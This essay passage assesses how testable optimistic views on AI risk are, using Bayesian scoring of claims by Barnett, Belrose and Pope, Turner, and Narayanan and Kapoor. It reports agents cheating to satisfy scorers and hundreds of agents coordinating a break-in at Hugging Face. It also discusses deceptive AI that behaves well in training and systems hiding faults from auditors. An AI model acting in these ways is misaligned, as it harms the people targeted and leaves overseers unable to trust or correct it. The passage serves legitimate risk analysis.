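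Yudkowsky and Soares say there will be no "simple, predictable relationship" between what developers think they are ordering and what the AI ends up wanting. Researchers could test this now by describing a model's training to people who have never used the model and asking them to forecast how it behaves in unfamiliar situations. If Barnett and colleagues are right, those forecasts should clearly beat the base rate. When one pessimistic respondent said in 2023 that a description of GPT-4's training would have let him predict its behaviour, he was defending his own record, but he also conceded part of the optimists' point, that training had predictable results at least up to GPT-4.

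However, "what you train for" could mean what the developers intended or what the training rewarded. Agents that cheat on hard tasks are doing something their developers didn't intend, but the scoring program may have rewarded it. Suppose a pessimist had given frequent cheating a probability of 0.5. If an optimist who meant intentions had given it 0.1, observing it would favor the pessimist by 5 to 1. If an optimist who meant rewards had given it 0.7, observing it would favor the optimist by 1.4 to 1. The cheating therefore counts against the claim about intentions, which is the only reassuring one.

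### One try or many

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence, because they can test their methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a long continuum between powerless AI and AI that could take over the world. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't conquer the world. They argue that AI at that stage would resist control in some circumstances and not in others, which would give people time to notice and correct problems. They point out that OpenAI made its models far more compliant between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, observing problems and patching them.

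This view makes a sudden jump from powerless to unstoppable improbable. Barnett and colleagues consider only an instantaneous jump, but a gradual rise could also be too fast for companies to correct serious faults. For example, companies might need six months to find and repair a fault, while AI passes through the Microsoft stage in three. Barnett and colleagues estimate neither period. The improvement up to GPT-5 doesn't settle the matter, because Yudkowsky and Soares agree that engineers can test ideas on weak systems but doubt that the ideas will still work on strong ones.

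The claim about precedents is easier to score if somebody lists the precedents in advance. Otherwise the result depends on how specifically we describe an incident. "Agents cheated to get a high score" had many precedents before July 2026, while "hundreds of agents coordinated a break-in at another company" had few if any. Suppose an optimist gives each new serious incident a 90% chance of matching something on an agreed list, and a pessimist gives it 60%. Relative to the pessimist, the optimist gains about 0.6 bits for each incident that matches and loses 2 bits for each that doesn't.

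### "AI is easy to control"

*AI is easy to control*, a 2023 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% and calls it "a tail risk worth considering". The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, quotes both the figure and the phrase in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. The 1% estimate is about as sharp as Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty, and equally untested.

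One of their reasons is that AIs are "white boxes", meaning that researchers can inspect and change every number inside a network, which nobody can do with a human brain. If this is a claim about understanding, it implies that researchers with full access to a system would probably be able to work out what it was trying to do. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* objects that having these numbers is far from understanding them, and that research on understanding them is slow. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is consistent with this objection, since the investigators inferred the agents' motives mainly from written records. But they were outsiders, so their methods are weak evidence of what OpenAI could have learned from the networks themselves.

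One commenter on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* also couldn't tell whether Belrose and Pope's argument covered AI much smarter than any human or only language models not much smarter than the smartest people. The commenter was very optimistic about those language models too. If Belrose and Pope meant only those models, many pessimists could accept their argument and still expect catastrophe.

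In the same debate, someone asked whether everyone could agree in advance to disavow the essay if developers trained future powerful AI in a meaningfully different way from language models. A defender of the essay refused because he thought its argument applied more widely. His refusal makes the view sharper, since failures of other kinds of AI would also count against it.

The defender also argued that training can easily prevent deception. He estimated that the shortest descriptions of an AI with good goals and a deceptive one differ in length by at most 1 to 1,000 bits, so a little data would be enough to tell them apart. If shorter descriptions make hypotheses more probable, a difference of 1,000 bits corresponds to prior odds of 2 to the power of 1,000. Enough training examples could outweigh even those odds if each favoured the honest system by a fraction of a bit. But a deceptive system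 that behaves perfectly during training gives the same answers as an honest one, so each example has a Bayes factor of 1 and provides no evidence, however many there are. The argument works only if developers can find situations in which the two would behave differently.

### Turner's predictions

Alex Turner's 2023 list was closer to experiments, and his examples (Constitutional AI, steering vectors and the maze network) also have implications for later systems.

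Turner concluded from the success of Constitutional AI that language models are good at judging their own outputs. He cited a paper in which GPT-4 and human graders disagreed about which answers were helpful and harmless, and the humans turned out to be at fault in 80% of the disagreements. He expected developers to have future agents evaluate their own plans, and thought good self-evaluation would make those agents less likely to carry out immoral ones. On this view, capable agents are unlikely to often proceed with plans they could recognise as wrong. In the July break-in, one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, while hundreds of others went ahead. Turner may be right that the models can judge such plans, but the break-in is evidence against the further assumption that they will act on their judgement.

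If Turner was right about steering vectors, subtracting a system's tendency to seek power probably wouldn't always make it much less capable. He inferred that tool-like AI, which helps people without pursuing goals of its own, was far more feasible than many pessimists believed, but added that it might not be commercially attractive. Companies have since put great effort into agents. This is consistent with Turner's claim about feasibility, but a safe design offers little protection if companies don't build it.

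The maze network led Turner to doubt that training produces one unified goal which an AI pursues in every situation. The agents that spent days trying to satisfy a scorer do not show otherwise, because they were working on a single test, and a person can be obsessed with an exam without making exams a goal in life. To test Turner's claim, researchers would have to follow the same model across many unrelated tasks and see whether it kept pursuing the same goal. Turner said he was happy to bet on further experiments, so he was at least willing to have his predictions scored.

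### A "very weak claim" about normal technology

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They describe what they consider the median outcome and say they have not tried to quantify probabilities. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because factories had to reorganise around it.

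In September 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology" in their newsletter of the same name. They wrote that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology, so improving a system's design can't remove them. They described this as "a very weak claim" that many readers find almost tautological. They also wrote that neither disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 nor a breakthrough announced tomorrow should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view.

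A reader of the newsletter asked what could refute the view if fast and slow adoption, and large and small harms, all count as variants of normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems design better AI systems with little human help. This admission keeps the view from being vacuous, but it is hard to reconcile with ignoring breakthroughs. Suppose someone gives their view a 50% chance of being wrong if self-improvement happens and 10% if it doesn't, and thinks self-improvement has a 10% chance. The overall chance that the view is wrong is then 14%. If a breakthrough raises the chance of self-improvement to 25%, the chance that the view is wrong rises to 20%. A breakthrough can leave that chance unchanged only if it doesn't make self-improvement more likely.

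Some of their predictions are more specific. They said 2027 would look pretty much like 2025. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think good human forecasters are already nearly as accurate as the available information allows.

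Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* compared two AI forecasters with a human superforecaster on one long-range question. The AI forecasts were 7% and 8.8%, and the human's was 5 to 10%. These results fit the view that AIs and humans are both near the limit of accuracy, but they also fit the view that AI has just caught up and is about to move ahead. Telling the two apart would take many resolved questions. To test the prediction about persuasion, people would first have to agree on what is against someone's interests. An AI that was unusually good at getting people to give to charity, for example, might not count.

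The claim that adoption is slow is easier to test. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI released them. In an American survey, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that safety concerns will delay the use of advanced AI for decades. Both sides could name an activity and forecast how common it will be the following year. Narayanan has listed suitable measures in slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, including studies of how much AI helps workers, surveys of AI use and economic indicators.

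### What the two sides signed together

In July 2025, people who wrote *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) sets out what they agreed on. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote it with three people who had co-written *AI 2027*.

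They all expected that "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything top humans can, would probably not arrive before 2029. They thought that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would not be able to discover new science independently. They also thought AI might beat the best humans on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

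The statement about existing tests hardly counts as a forecast, because "possible" excludes nothing. "Probably not before 2029" is better, but it doesn't show how much the signatories differ. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, so he might have given it a 40% chance of arriving by early 2029. Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor would have said 2%. They would then score 0.7 bits better than him if it doesn't arrive by then, and 4.3 bits worse if it does. They have also said that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed or stopped being useful. They expect humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years, which is a definite claim but can't be checked soon.

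One forecast already looks doubtful, though this favours neither side because both had signed it. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that AI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors examined Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system for $916. They criticised Google for withholding the code and records needed to check the claim, but accepted that there was "mounting evidence" that agents can work alone, or nearly so, for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks.

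The joint statement also says that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore less optimistic about training than Barnett and colleagues are. Their optimism about safety depends on controlling AI without first aligning it, which they said in their guide "doesn't even seem particularly hard". *AI 2027* agrees about weak systems but expects such controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

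Slow adoption doesn't provide that safety by itself, because an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it, as Kapoor and Narayanan explained in another post that month. Their separate argument about misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders and on how well society prepares. They don't expect the transition to be smooth by default, and they consider schools, hospitals and power grids poorly defended. Steady employment figures therefore support their forecast about jobs but provide very little evidence about misuse.

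### Do errors about capability count against control?

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast AI's 2026 score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. The median forecast was 14%, and the reported score was 33%. The institute cautioned that the comparison is uncertain because the problem sets differ, but it thinks the median expert is underestimating AI progress in general.

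These experts aren't a group of optimists, so their error isn't simply evidence against optimism. It is also only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected AI to do well on tests and argued that test scores are a poor guide to how useful it is at work. It doesn't contradict Belrose and Pope, who could accept a score of 100% and still say that the system is easy to control.

If someone is optimistic because she expects slow progress to leave time for safety work, as in the earlier example, then AI systems performing better than she expected should raise her probability of catastrophe. But she can remain an optimist if she still thinks control is likely even when progress is fast.

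The error might also make us trust her judgement less. This is a weaker reason to change our minds, because forecasting a coding score takes different knowledge from foreseeing what a powerful system would do. Anyone who trusts optimists less for such errors should also trust pessimists less when they overestimate the speed of progress, as *AI 2027* did in its coding forecast for 2025.

### Could anything show that problems won't be found and fixed?

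The claim that "problems will be found and fixed" can seem compatible with any sequence of incidents, because a quiet year suggests that companies have fixed the problems and a bad year suggests that they are finding them. People have already interpreted the July break-in in opposite ways. One interpretation is in the title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* instead takes recent incidents as a sign that theoretical arguments about losing control "are now being borne out by reality".

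The optimist can make the claim sharper by saying how often repairs will last. Suppose companies announce six fixes, and we check whether each fault returns in the next model. The optimist gives each fault a 20% chance of returning, and the pessimist gives it 60%. If one returns, the result favours the optimist by 10.7 to 1:

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.4}\right)^5 \times \frac{0.2}{0.6} \approx 10.7$$

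If four faults return, that result favours the pessimist by about 20 to 1. The faults have to be defined narrowly enough that a company can't call a returning fault new.

If developers are good at finding problems, they should also usually notice them before anyone else does. Hugging Face reported the July intrusion five days before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours. One case is weak evidence, but several would count against the "found" half of the claim. A defender could reply that the same thing might not happen with a released product, because the agents were operating under reduced safeguards, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states.

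Counting repairs can't reveal faults that nobody has noticed. According to EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, the main disagreement is over whether we will see and fix problems as they arise or whether the important ones will stay hidden until we lose control. Biologists face a similar difficulty when they estimate how many fish live in a lake, so they mark and release some fish, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

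Two teams could search the same AI system for faults and use the overlap between their lists to estimate the total. If one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists, the estimate is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. Together they have found 23, so only about two remain. If just three are on both lists, the estimate is 100, and about 68 remain. An optimist should expect a large overlap, and a small one would count against his view. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If a system deliberately hides its worst faults from both teams, the overlap could be large and the estimate far too low, so a large overlap should reassure a pessimist less than a small one should worry an optimist.

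The table sorts the optimists' main claims as the earlier one sorted the pessimists', and uses "silent" in the same sense.

| Claim | Optimists about control | Optimists about slow adoption | Resolved by November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint: whether AI causes a catastrophe | Sharp in Belrose and Pope's 1%, otherwise mostly silent | Silent: the distant future is beyond what they think anyone can foresee | No |
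| Speed: when powerful AI arrives and changes society | Mostly silent | Fairly sharp: probably no strong AGI before 2029, and effects over decades | No |
| Mechanism: why AI stays safe | Silent, though definite in words: training shapes motives and repeated repair works | Silent, though definite in words: limits outside AI allow control without alignment | Partly: cheating counts against the claim that AI learns what its developers intend |
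| Near-term behaviour: what AI does before it could take over | Fairly sharp on some of Turner's experiments, diffuse on which incidents have precedents | Fairly sharp on autonomy and forecasting, diffuse on how 2027 will resemble 2025 | Partly: steering succeeded in early experiments, and agents already work alone for long periods on some tasks |
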